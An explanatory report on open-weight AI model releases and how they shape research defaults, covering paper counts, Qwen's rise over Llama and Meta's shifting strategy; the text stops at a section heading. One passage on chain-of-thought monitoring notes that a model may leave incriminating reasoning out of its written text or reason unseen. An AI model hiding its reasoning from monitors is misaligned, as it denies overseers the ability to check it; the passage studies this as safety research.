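# Open releases of AI models and tools, and how they shape what researchers study

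## What is an open release, and what does it let researchers do?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In an open release, a developer publishes such a model, or the materials used to make it, in a form that outsiders can download and work on. Open releases matter to research mostly because of cost. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. University departments cannot afford this, so most academics who study language models study ones that others have trained and released. What developers publish therefore has some influence on what researchers study.

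### How a language model comes to exist

The developer first chooses an architecture, the arrangement of computations that turns input text into a prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one). Most leading models use the transformer, whose characteristic part, attention, lets the computation at each word draw on the most relevant earlier words. A new network can't make useful predictions yet because its millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, start out random.

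The developer next collects an enormous amount of text, largely from the internet, then filters it and removes duplicates. During pre-training, software feeds this text through the network, measures how wrong each prediction was, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which continues text well but does not yet behave like an assistant. In post-training, the developer teaches it to do so by training it on worked examples and then applying reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can confirm are correct, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. The weights now store everything the model has learned. Anyone who has them, along with code that carries out the architecture's computations and enough hardware, can run the model.

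The Allen Institute for AI publishes unusually full accounts of how it trains its models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors, with roughly 47 days for pre-training and the stages directly after it, and 9 for post-training. At two dollars per processor-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. This figure mostly covers applying a recipe the team had already chosen, so a group that had to develop its own would pay more. The model is also only mid-sized, much smaller than the largest ones.

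### What a developer can publish

Each stage leaves something behind that the developer can share or keep. There is the training data, the code that prepared it and the code that ran the training. There are the final weights. There are also checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights at particular points during training. For the institute's first model of this line, *OLMo* (2024) lists more than 500 checkpoints, one for every 1,000 training steps, together with tools for looking up which text the model had processed at each step. With the final weights alone a researcher can find out that a model has some ability. With checkpoints the researcher can find out when the ability appeared, and with the data order, what the model had just been trained on. (EleutherAI's Pythia models had already combined open weights, data and code in 2023.)

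Developers and outsiders also release tooling, meaning software for training, running, fine-tuning and inspecting models. Tooling gets less attention than weights, but it supports some architectures better than others. If the usual software cannot run a model, researchers can do much less with it than its licence allows.

How much a developer publishes varies a lot. Three points on the range are enough for most purposes:

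| Degree of openness | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | A chat window or a programming interface (API); the developer runs the model | Anthropic's Claude |
| Open-weight | The trained weights, free to download and run, whatever else the developer withholds | DeepSeek's R1 |
| Fully open | The weights, the training data and the training code | Olmo 3 |

People often call all downloadable models "open source", which blurs the line between the second and third rows. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserved the term for models that come with their data and code. Lambert's main example of a model in between was Nvidia's Nemotron, since Nvidia publishes much of the data but not all of it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, asks AI developers only for sufficiently detailed information about the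 data. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) notes that this concession remains contested. Some open-weight models also have licences with conditions on branding or revenue, which matter more to companies than to laboratories.

Ettinger and colleagues give an example of how much the missing data can matter. Many researchers test new reinforcement-learning methods on open-weight models whose training data only the developer has seen. If that data included the test questions, a method can look effective even if it does nothing. In some experiments, rewards unrelated to the right answer improved scores as much as correct rewards did. With a fully open model, a researcher can search the training data to rule this out.

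### What researchers do with weights

The most direct evidence comes from *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. It covers eight open-weight model families, from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to Meta's Llama 3 (2024). For each family, Miller and colleagues took up to 100 of the most-cited papers that named it in the title or abstract. They read about 550 papers and kept the 258 that used a model in a way that required access to its weights. For comparison, they reviewed about 200 papers on closed models, mainly GPT-4 and Claude 3, and found 137 that used one. They then sorted these uses into eight kinds.

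| Use | What it involves | Share of the 258 papers | Does it require weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Training the model further for a particular task or subject | 67% | Mostly |
| Examination | Analysing weights and internal activity | 27% | Mostly |
| Compression | Shrinking the model so that it runs on less hardware | 27% | Yes |
| Modification | Other changes to the model, for instance to its attention computation | 16% | Yes |
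| Continued pretraining | Broadening general knowledge with large amounts of new text | 8% | Yes |
| Combination | Merging models, or joining a language model to an image model | 8% | Yes |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measuring how models run on particular chips | 1% | Yes |
| Prompting | Giving the model inputs and studying its outputs | Left out of the count | No |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers did several of these things. "Mostly" covers the two cases where a closed provider offers a restricted version of the same use. OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which Miller and colleagues used as their yardstick, accepted a file of at most 512 megabytes and reported a few summary measures of training progress. Researchers could not look inside the model or try a new fine-tuning technique. Hardly anyone used the service for research. None of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 papers in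 the original sample fine-tuned a closed model, and the team had to search separately to find eight papers that fine-tuned OpenAI's older GPT-3 models.

Miller and colleagues included only papers that needed model weights and excluded those that only prompted an open model, so the 67% measures how common fine-tuning is in weight-dependent research, not in research generally. Selecting papers by citations and by model names in abstracts also skews the sample, and none of the eight model families had open training data. These limitations affect the percentages much more than the classification itself, because a different sample would not change whether compressing a model requires its weights.

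Work on a released model can also produce methods that are used well beyond that model. In 2022, university researchers modified GPT-2 to use an attention algorithm that was faster and needed less memory. At least seven other papers in the CSET sample later used that algorithm.

Prompting is the one research method that a closed model supports well, but the results can be less reliable than those from an open model. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) examine what access researchers need to draw different kinds of conclusion. A closed model is enough to prove that something is possible, or to generate candidate solutions that can be verified. Measuring how well a model performs is harder, because the developer may change the model without notice. Between March and June 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 kept the same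 names, but their scores on a test of recognising prime numbers moved by up to 60%. Researchers also can't be sure what they are measuring, because commercial products add hidden instructions, filters and sometimes web search to the language model. Downloading a model's weights solves both problems. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that researchers can't work out a model's internal mechanisms if it is closed, and that weights are only sometimes enough, because some questions also require the training data or code.

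Companies also shut down closed models. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. About a third of the papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic relied on at least one that the company had since shut down.

### The research default

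A research default is the model or design that researchers use unless they have a reason not to. Nobody can observe defaults directly across a whole field, but the share of papers that use a given model is a reasonable stand-in. To measure this, Dong and colleagues had a language model list every model the researchers used in each paper. They checked a sample of 100 papers by hand and found that the lists were about 95% accurate. They then recorded whether each paper used each type of model. Of the papers published since 2023, 53.6% used at least one open-weight language model and 47.8% used at least one closed model from the three large companies, with many papers using both.

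A yes-or-no count of whether papers use a model is crude because a paper that builds its whole argument on the model counts the same as one that includes it in one row of a comparison, and papers that use open-weight models typically use three of them. The count also doesn't show why researchers chose the model. The share would be high if they used it out of habit, but also if they weighed the alternatives each time and kept choosing it. A high share can therefore establish that a default exists, but explaining why takes other evidence.

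The word "default" can also apply at three different levels, and it is easy to slide between them:

- **A model family**, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. The measure is the share of papers that use any member of the family.
- **An architecture**, such as the transformer. The measure is the share of papers whose models have that design, whoever made them.
- **A training method**, such as reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The measure is the share of papers whose models came out of that kind of training.

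A model's family, architecture and training can vary separately. A laboratory that switched from Llama 3 to Qwen2.5 changed model families but still studied transformers. Olmo 3's "Think" and "Instruct" versions share an architecture and a base model but differ in the training that followed. A release could therefore displace every rival family without changing which architecture researchers study.

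### What would make a design more alignable?

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and of telling whether they are doing it. A more alignable design is an architecture or training method that someone has reason to think makes a model's behaviour easier to understand, check or correct.

An open release can be a model with internals simple enough to read. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to many others, so it is very hard to trace how the network arrives at an output. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with most of their weights fixed at zero. They found that the part of the network responsible for a simple task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. They expect models trained this way will probably never match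 the most capable ones, because the training is so inefficient.

The other is a model that writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers, so that a person or another program can check it for signs of trouble. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain that information in a transformer passes upward through a fixed number of layers, and can get from a late layer back to an early one only through the text the model has written so far. A long enough sequence of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, which people can read by default. Designs that feed internal numbers back into the network without turning them into words would remove that requirement. Korbak and colleagues also note that a model may leave the incriminating part out of the text, and that some harmful actions don't require long reasoning.

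Researchers disagree about which designs belong on the list. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, argue that written reasoning is already becoming unreliable as a safeguard, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of reasoning without writing it down. They would divide a model into labelled compartments, so that a monitor can see when the parts that handle, say, virology or deception are active. So far this is a proposal with a list of experiments to run. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) is more hopeful about written reasoning. It reports that training a model to keep its reasoning informative works, though whether the gains survive further training is unknown. But Korbak and colleagues had warned that rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks might make the text a worse guide to what the model is doing. Depending on whether that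 happens, this kind of intervention could make a training method more alignable or less.

There is a similar dispute about architecture. Many people concerned with AI safety believe that nobody understands current models because they are built from huge matrices of numbers, and that AI should use other components. The essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues that these matrices may well be the easiest to understand of the known ways to build a general intelligence, and that most of the difficulty comes from the complexity of what the network learns. If so, changing the architecture to make models easier to understand would help less than its advocates hope.

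Anyone who hopes to use open releases to make AI safer has two questions to answer. Do releases determine which models researchers study by default, or do researchers converge on certain models for reasons that don't depend on what anyone publishes? If releases do have this influence, can someone use it deliberately to make a more alignable design the one researchers ordinarily study?

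## Which released models do researchers use, and how did Qwen overtake Llama?

In the first years after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, academics who wanted an open-weight model usually chose one of Meta's Llama models. By the first half of 2026, they usually chose Qwen, from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Two large counts of research papers provide evidence about this change, but their main results seem contradictory. Meta has a wide lead in one and Qwen in the other, so interpreting them requires knowing how the researchers counted.

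### Two ways of counting

Dong and colleagues found open-weight models in just over half of the ACL Anthology's papers since 2023 and sorted those models by developer. Meta's models appear in 15,126 papers, Alibaba's Qwen models in 8,788, Mistral AI's in 5,359, Google's in 4,372 and DeepSeek's in 3,815. The counts include only papers that ran a model, whether to train it, prompt it or use it as a baseline. The team had a language model read the papers, with instructions to leave out anything a paper only cited and to quote a passage as evidence for each entry. When they repeated this with a different language model, the two sets of results agreed 96.7% of the time.

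Most of the open-weight models in these papers are small. Where the size is known, the median is 8 billion parameters, and models with 7 or 8 billion account for 44% of mentions. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 gigabytes of memory at the usual precision, so it fits on a single graphics card, and many university groups don't have much more hardware than that. Use of the bigger models is more concentrated in a few institutions. Dong and colleagues measured this with the Gini index, which is zero when every institution uses the models equally and approaches one when a single institution accounts for all the use. In 2026 the index was 0.90 for open-weight models above 70 billion parameters, and between 0.82 and 0.83 for those with 10 billion or fewer.

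*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) covered much more of science, searching 21.3 million full-text articles from every field. Names from 98 model families appeared in 339,787 papers, but many were false matches, such as "solar" referring to the sun rather than the language model SOLAR. A classifier removed these, leaving 220,844 papers. A second classifier removed papers whose authors mentioned a model without using it, for instance when describing earlier work, leaving 178,531. Dunivin then excluded statements disclosing that authors had used ChatGPT or a similar product to polish the manuscript. This left 167,451 papers, of which 157,446 date from January 2023 to June 2026.

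The step most open to error is deciding whether a paper uses a model or only mentions it. On passages it had not seen, the classifier agreed with a larger language model's labels 89% of the time, and those labels matched Dunivin's own in 92% of cases. Dunivin hid each mentioned model's name from the classifier so that it could not learn to assume a paper used a model because the model was popular. The errors probably affect the percentages for every model family by a similar amount and are unlikely to have produced a 20-point lead for one family over another.

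Dunivin then separated papers that use a single model family (40% of the total) from papers that use several (60%). Researchers who use several families are mostly comparing them, and may include one because reviewers expect it, while those who use a single family have had to choose one. The table shows Dunivin's shares for the first half of 2026 alongside the totals from the ACL Anthology.

| Models | ACL Anthology papers, 2018 to June 2026 (Dong and colleagues) | Share of papers using several families, 2026 (Dunivin) | Share of papers using one family, 2026 (Dunivin) |
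|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT (closed) | 19,619 | 64.6% | 44.2% |
| Alibaba's Qwen | 8,788 | 62.1% | 22.0% |
| Meta's Llama | 15,126 | 41.3% | 8.6% |
| Google's Gemini (closed) | 4,793 | 32.9% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek | 3,815 | 26.2% | 3.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude (closed) | 3,383 | 24.4% | 4.0% |
| Google's Gemma | 4,372 | 14.6% | 1.9% |
| Mistral | 5,359 | 12.1% | 0.8% |

(The ACL column counts by company, so Meta's and Google's totals may include a few older models outside the named family.)

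Dunivin's paper counts imply that Qwen appears in about 48% of the papers from early 2026 and Llama in about 30%, counting both papers that compare model families and papers that use only one. Qwen's share is one and a half times Llama's among papers that compare families, and more than two and a half times Llama's among those where researchers had to pick one.

### Why Meta leads one count and Qwen the other

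The two counts disagree mostly because they cover different periods. Dong and colleagues counted every paper through June 2026, when Llama models had been available to researchers for 40 months. Qwen had had about 21 months to accumulate papers, counting from the September 2024 release of Qwen2.5, the earliest Qwen model in Lambert's list of open-weight models important to research. Dunivin's percentages cover only papers from the latest half-year. The total shows how much of the published literature uses a model family, but a family can keep the larger total for years after it has lost the lead in new work, so the share of recent papers is a better guide to what researchers choose now.

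Llama's share of papers that compare several model families fell from a peak of 58.7% in 2024 to 41.3% in 2026. Its share of papers that use only one family peaked at 12.0% in 2025 and then fell to 8.6%.

The two studies also cover different fields. The ACL Anthology contains almost only research on language processing. Dunivin's collection includes medicine, psychology and engineering, where researchers more often use a language model as a tool, to sort patient records or code interview transcripts, than study the model itself. Computer science is the main subject of 71% of Dunivin's papers that compare model families but only 56% of those that use a single family. The two studies' results are similar where their subjects are closest. In 2026, 88% of papers at the three main language-processing conferences used at least one open-weight model, as did 87% of Dunivin's papers that compare families.

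People sometimes rank models by how many papers mention them, which is much easier than counting how many papers use them. About a fifth of the papers in Dunivin's collection that named a real language model mentioned it without using it. Counting mentions probably favours older model families, because authors keep describing influential models in their introductions long after they stop running them.

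Dong and colleagues also give yearly shares for the main conferences, and these show which models the open-weight ones replaced.

| Year | Open-weight language models | Closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic | BERT-era models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 23% | 33% | 82% |
| 2024 | 67% | 62% | 59% |
| 2025 | 82% | 65% | 44% |
| 2026 (to June) | 88% | 65% | 31% |

BERT is a small network that Google published in 2018. It encodes text for tasks such as classification and does not write answers. For several years, BERT and its many variants were the field's standard models. Use of open-weight language models grew as use of the BERT family declined. The share of papers using closed models has barely changed since 2024, because most researchers who adopted an open-weight model kept using a closed one too. BERT's history also suggests how slowly researchers move away from a standard model.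 Five years after its release, models of its generation still appeared in four out of five papers, and after eight years they appear in almost a third.

### Closed models, and how long they last

The most widely used models in this research are still closed. OpenAI's models appear in 95% of the ACL papers that use any closed model, and their total of 19,619 papers exceeds Meta's. All the closed-model companies outside the big three total 1,716 papers. In Dunivin's wider collection, GPT's share of papers that use a single model family fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026, still twice Qwen's share. GPT also leads narrowly among papers that compare families, though this may be because it is the conventional closed model to compare against. Qwen is therefore the research default only among open-weight models, which are also the only ones researchers can inspect or modify.

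A default of this kind depends on a company continuing to run the model. Companies usually deprecate a closed model first, announcing that it will be withdrawn, and shut it down some months later. Of the ACL papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6% used at least one version that had been deprecated by June 2026. For 1,348 papers, every closed model they used from those three companies had already been shut down, so nobody can rerun those experiments through an official service.

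The lifetimes of closed models vary widely. OpenAI offered a preview of GPT-4.5 for less than five months in 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has appeared in more ACL papers than any other Claude model, in June 2024 and shut it down in October 2025. OpenAI scheduled the June 2023 version of GPT-4 for shutdown in October 2026, after a little over three years. A doctoral student who builds a thesis on a closed model has a fair chance of losing access to it before finishing.

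The 71.6% figure is approximate because only 14% of mentions of closed models give an exact version. Most authors write something like "GPT-4", so Dong and colleagues had to assume that the official dates for that line of models applied. They could not assign a date to nearly a third of mentions, often just "ChatGPT", and therefore regard their figures as a lower bound. An assumed date could be wrong for a particular paper, but the broad finding doesn't depend on individual cases, since companies usually retire whole lines of models together.

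### How much of the growth came from China

Among papers that use one model family, the share using an open-weight one rose every year and reached 44.0% in 2026. Dunivin tested whether this happened because Chinese companies began to release very good models, all of them open-weight, and researchers in China adopted them. Another plausible explanation is that researchers listened to the many advocates of open science who have urged them to switch to open-weight models.

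Dunivin analyzed 48,129 single-family papers with a known country for the first or last author, and counted a paper as Chinese-affiliated if either worked at an institution in China. After adjusting for publication date and subfield, Chinese-affiliated papers had 2.23 times the odds of using an open-weight model. For example, if a paper with no link to China had a 25% chance of using one, a Chinese-affiliated paper from the same subfield and date would have about a 43% chance. Without the adjustment for subfield, the odds ratio was 2.87, so part of the raw difference arises because Chinese institutions publish more in subfields where open-weight models are common among all researchers.

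Open-weight use in this sample rose by 23.1 percentage points between 2023 and 2026, and Dunivin then divided that rise among groups of papers. Each group's contribution is the rise in its open-weight use multiplied by its average share of the sample, plus the change in its share multiplied by its average open-weight use.

| Group of papers | Contribution to the 23.1-point rise | Estimated chance of using a Chinese open-weight model, 2026 | Estimated chance of using another open-weight model, 2026 |
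|---|---|---|---|
| First or last author at a Chinese institution | 10.2 points | 37.1% | 15.0% |
| Chinese-named first or last author, no Chinese institution | 3.7 points | 15.4% | about the same as papers with no link |
| No observed link to China | 9.2 points | 9.2% | 18.5% |

Chinese institutions therefore account for about 44% of the growth, though they produced only about a quarter of the sample's papers in 2026. (The match with the 44.0% above is a coincidence.) The two right-hand columns of estimates are stronger evidence about motive. Researchers at Chinese institutions use slightly fewer open-weight models made outside China than other researchers do, whereas they should also use more of these if they cared more about openness.

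Dunivin concludes that the growth reflects the rise of particular model families and has little to do with a commitment to open science. The evidence supports this for Chinese-affiliated papers but is less clear for the rest. Papers with no observed link to China contributed 9.2 points, or about 40% of the growth, and in 2026 their authors still preferred open-weight models from outside China over Chinese ones by two to one. Some of these researchers may well have wanted openness for its own sake.

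Dunivin had an author's country for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen. Country information was also scarcer that year for authors with Chinese names than for others, so the missing papers probably include many from China, and the true Chinese contribution may be larger than 44%. The calculation also leaves out papers that compare several model families, where Qwen is most common. The 44% is an arithmetic contribution and doesn't explain why researchers in China use Qwen. They might prefer it because it handles Chinese well, because colleagues use it, because it is cheap, or because American companies restrict access to their services from China, and Dunivin's data can't separate these reasons.

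Restricted access, the last of those reasons, evidently did not stop Chinese laboratories from using GPT, so it can't be the main reason they use Qwen, at least in language-processing research. In the ACL audit, authors in China used a closed American model in 55.5% of their papers, almost the same as the American rate of 56.4%. They used open-weight models more often than American authors did, in 68.3% of papers against 56.5%.

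### How Llama became the default

Meta announced LLaMA (later written Llama) in February 2023, in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. It initially gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved case by case, and the licence forbade commercial use. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights publicly. Some of the research that used LLaMA might have been done with another model anyway.

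Meta deliberately made Llama 2 widely available in July 2023. Companies could use it commercially for free unless they had more than 700 million monthly users, a limit that excluded few companies besides Meta's largest competitors. The license still restricted research, because it barred users from training other language models on Llama's output, even though using a model's output is a standard way to get training data cheaply. Meta dropped that rule with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, but required the name of any model trained this way to begin with "Llama".

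Alibaba and DeepSeek used ordinary software licences with almost no conditions. Most Qwen models carry the Apache 2.0 licence and DeepSeek's carry the MIT licence, both of which let people use, change and sell the models as long as they keep the copyright notice. In May 2025 Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog, quoted Lambert's view that Llama and Gemma had "very restrictive licenses" compared with Chinese models, so a company's IT department might refuse them. Google's terms for the first three generations of Gemma reserved a right to restrict use remotely, but Gemma 4 moved to Apache 2.0. Lambert notes that many such conditions have never come before a court, and that people have mostly not followed the branding rules.

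Llama's decline is hard to explain by its licence, because its share of comparison papers peaked in 2024, when the terms were no looser than in 2025. The licence's restriction on companies with hundreds of millions of users rarely affects university researchers, who also rarely have a legal department that reads the terms.

In an open letter of July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained why the company gives its models away. Meta did not sell access to its models, so releasing them took no revenue from it. Outside developers would improve the models and the software around them. Meta also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's AI as its apps depend on Apple's phones. In the lecture, Lambert describes Meta as one of the companies that want to commoditise their complements, which are things that make a company's own product more valuable. Petrol is a complement to cars,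 for example, so a car maker gains when petrol gets cheaper. Meta earns its money from advertising, and cheap AI helps it fill its apps and target its advertisements.

Meta had these reasons to continue only while the models were cheap relative to the benefit, and the models became much more expensive. Lambert, in *Interconnects*, a newsletter on open models, wrote that very few businesses have a real monetary reason to build them, and that the argument for commoditising one's complements is hard to follow through on as costs rise.

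### Llama 4 and the closed interval

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4. The version Meta had entered in a popular public ranking turned out to be tuned for conversation and different from the one people could download. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) later described the reaction to the Llama family as "middling" among users and in independent rankings.

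Llama 4's size may have mattered more to academics than the ranking. The smaller of the two models Meta released has 109 billion total parameters, more than thirteen times the median in the ACL papers, and few university groups could fine-tune it. Anyone who wanted a Llama model of the usual research size had to stay with Llama 3.1 or 3.2, which were well over a year old by early 2026.

Meta then released no new model for about a year. In April 2026, after reorganising its AI work into a group called Meta Superintelligence Labs, it released Muse Spark, a closed model. *Life After Llama* called this a pivot away from Meta's open-weights strategy. Muse Spark 1.1, also closed, followed in July, and TheSequence's *Spark, Compute, and the Two Metas* (2026) identified it as the first Meta model with a price. Developers paid $1.25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $4.25 per million it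 produced. Meta now had sales that open releases could reduce, so Zuckerberg's old argument that such releases cost it no sales no longer applied.

A month later the company changed direction again. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters that can run on one graphics card. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta had also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its more powerful model, within a few weeks. Zuckerberg published an essay of more than 6,000 words on the same day. According to Chan's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026), its main argument is that advanced AI should be widely distributed because control by a few companies, institutions or governments would leave everyone else worse off. This case is more political than the one he made in 2024.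 Fortune (2026) suggested commercial motives, including regaining momentum after models that had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, reassuring investors, and standing out from rivals that keep their best systems closed.

Meta released the larger model on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that it has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for any one token. Different tokens use different parameters, so the computer has to hold all of them in memory. Meta's example of a desktop set-up is two Apple Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each. The common software for running models supported Muse Spark Open from the first day, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced tools for fine-tuning it and training it further with reinforcement learning. The model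 has another custom licence. According to Lambert, businesses that run the model as a service for others need a separate agreement above $20 million in revenue, which protects Meta from the competitors most likely to undercut its own paid service.

Both counts of research papers end in June 2026, before any of these open Muse models existed, so nobody yet knows whether the models will win researchers back. Muse Spark Open has about a hundred times as many parameters as the typical model in the ACL papers, and even a group that can run it may not be able to train it. Muse Glimmer looks better suited to academic work, but to win researchers back, Meta would probably also need to release even smaller models and keep releasing them.

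### How Qwen took over

Alibaba had meanwhile been releasing models steadily. Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024 in seven sizes, from half a billion to 72 billion parameters. Qwen3 followed in April 2025 with six ordinary models and two that, like Muse Spark Open, use only part of their weights for each token. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February 2026, and by the summer Qwen3.8 was out, which Dong and colleagues used to check their results.

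Researchers benefit when a model family comes in many sizes. A student with one graphics card and a laboratory with a cluster can work on the same family and compare results. A group can debug an experiment on a tiny model, where each run takes minutes, before running it on the full-size one. And when all the sizes are trained on similar data with similar methods, a researcher can test whether a behaviour grows or fades with scale. The ACL figures fit this account. Qwen models are the most common choice at 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, where Meta offered little or nothing comparable apart from its 70-billion-parameter models.

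Alibaba has its own commercial reasons for releasing free models. It runs one of the world's largest cloud-computing businesses, and people who adopt a free model still need to rent computers to run it. It has mostly kept its largest Qwen models closed, selling them under names such as Qwen-Max, and 566 ACL papers use closed models from Alibaba. Dunivin describes open release in general as an industrial strategy, which can attract developers, set standards and weaken competitors who charge for access.

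Researchers do not widely adopt a model just because a famous company releases its weights. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. In the first half of 2026, it appeared in 6.4% of papers that compared several model families and 0.7% of papers that used only one. These shares are low partly because papers appear months after the experiments, and Dunivin expects them to rise. But Mistral's models, which had been available since 2023, fell from 20.6% of comparison papers in 2024 to 12.1% in 2026.

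Qwen improved quickly in the same period that Meta stopped releasing small models, so it is hard to say how much of Qwen's lead comes from its own merits and how much from Meta's absence. The Chinese-affiliated papers suggest that Qwen would have gained a good deal even if Meta had continued. Researchers outside China have been slower to choose Chinese models, and many of them might have stayed with Llama if Meta had released a new 8-billion-parameter version.

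### What is a default worth when its sponsor can stop?

Meta stopped releasing Llama models after April 2025, but thousands of researchers were still running them in early 2026. Llama's share of comparison papers was then 41.3%, down by a little under a third from its peak. This continued use would have been impossible with a closed model. Researchers who have a copy of the weights do not need Meta's servers or its continued interest, and they can still repeat a 2023 paper's Llama 2 experiments on the same model.

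An open model thus loses its value to researchers more slowly than a closed one, and for a different reason. The old weights still work, but they no longer resemble the systems that companies now build. Researchers learn less each year from Llama 3.1 about how current models reason, or whether a safety method works on them. BERT has aged in the same way. It is still useful for classifying text, but hardly anyone would study it to learn what a modern assistant might do.

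Dependence on Qwen carries the same risk. Alibaba has no obligation to keep releasing open models, and it already sells closed ones alongside them. It can also change what the name refers to, as it did when it altered the architecture within the Qwen line, and researchers who upgrade out of habit will adopt the change. Dunivin describes dependence as being "distributed rather than dissolved" by the shift from American companies to Chinese ones. A sponsor's plans can also change quickly. Meta went from open to closed and most of the way back in eighteen months, and Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that the company intends to keep a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary.

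If a sponsor stops developing a model family and has published only the weights, outsiders can fine-tune the last version indefinitely, but they can't train its successor because they lack the data and the exact recipe. For this reason, outsiders couldn't continue Llama or Qwen, the families that researchers use most. Another group could take over a fully open model line such as Olmo 3 if it had a few million dollars and people with the expertise.

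## Why do researchers gather around a few models, and does release cause it?

When Llama declined, a large share of researchers moved to one family, Qwen, rather than spreading out over the dozens of other open-weight families. Release alone can't explain this, because developers release far more models than researchers study, and even OpenAI's free model, gpt-oss, attracted few researchers in its first year. Several pressures push researchers towards the same models. Some would affect a researcher working alone, while others get stronger as more people choose the same model.

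### What pushes researchers together

The cost of training explains why academics use released models at all. Fine-tuning an existing model often needs only 10,000 to 100,000 examples and costs a small fraction of what pre-training does, according to *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025). But every free model saves a researcher roughly the same amount, so cost doesn't explain why so many choose the same one.

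University hardware limits researchers to small models, but Meta, Alibaba, Google, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI have all released models of about 8 billion parameters. Hardware therefore explains why researchers gather around a particular model size better than why they gather around a particular model family.

The other pressures depend on what earlier researchers did. The best evidence about them comes from Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), who interviewed 26 researchers in language processing between November 2022 and May 2023 for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*.

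One such pressure is the need to compare results. Someone who invents a fine-tuning method has to show that it beats the older ones. If the older papers all used Llama 3.1 8B, using it again takes the least work, because anyone who picks another model has to rerun every earlier method on it. One interviewee recalled spending about 90% of the time re-implementing other people's papers. That work shrank once researchers began to publish code in a few common frameworks, but only for people who used those frameworks too.

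Some researchers think reviewers add to the pressure. One interviewee said that anyone who tries to "break the paradigm" gets bad reviews, "and that's fatal these days". Others said that reviewers accept a better benchmark score as a contribution in itself, but that authors have to argue for any other kind of result. Reviewers also expect stronger comparisons than they once did. One interviewee thought they now require a university system to match Google's accuracy, which nobody used to do. However, most complaints about peer review were that the field had grown so fast that junior researchers were doing much of the reviewing. Gururaja and colleagues heard only authors' views of reviewers and did not examine the reviews themselves, which would be better evidence of whether an unusual model hurts a paper's chances.

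Software is probably the strongest of these pressures. Gururaja and colleagues describe a "software lottery", in which researchers choose methods partly by how easy the available software makes them. One interviewee said that "things that software makes easy, people are going to do". By the time of the interviews, most of the field used PyTorch, a framework for building and training neural networks, and the libraries and website of the company Hugging Face, which let anyone load a published model in a few lines of code. Interviewees saw benefits, such as new students becoming productive in a few weeks instead of about six months. But the same tools made any project they did not support harder by comparison.

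Several mid-career researchers strongly disliked the programming language Python, and one called it "a horrible language". Even its fiercest critics used it for most of their work, because no other language had comparable tools or as many colleagues using it. Their behaviour is better evidence than a general complaint about conformity, because they preferred other languages and still mostly used Python.

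Gururaja and colleagues also measured how far the field had converged on one model. In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the ACL Anthology cited BERT. Only two other papers had ever been cited by more than a fifth of the Anthology's papers in a single year. They were the paper that introduced the transformer (27% in 2021) and GloVe, an earlier method of representing words as numbers (21% in 2019). Some papers cited BERT without using it, so the share that used it was lower.

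These interviews show that the pressures exist but not how strong they are. Almost all the interviewees worked at Western institutions. All had published at least three papers, so the sample leaves out people the pressures drove out of the field. One participant described colleagues from linguistics departments who had left because the field had become so focused on machine learning.

A default can also lose some of its appeal just because everyone has used it, which works against concentration. The interviewees said that after an important paper, many researchers apply the new method to one task after another, until the obvious projects run out and another success no longer surprises anybody. One interviewee said that BERT fine-tuned for yet another task would probably score well, but there would be nothing more to say about it. Researchers then start to look for the method's flaws, study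 how it works, or design a replacement.

### Arthur's model of increasing returns

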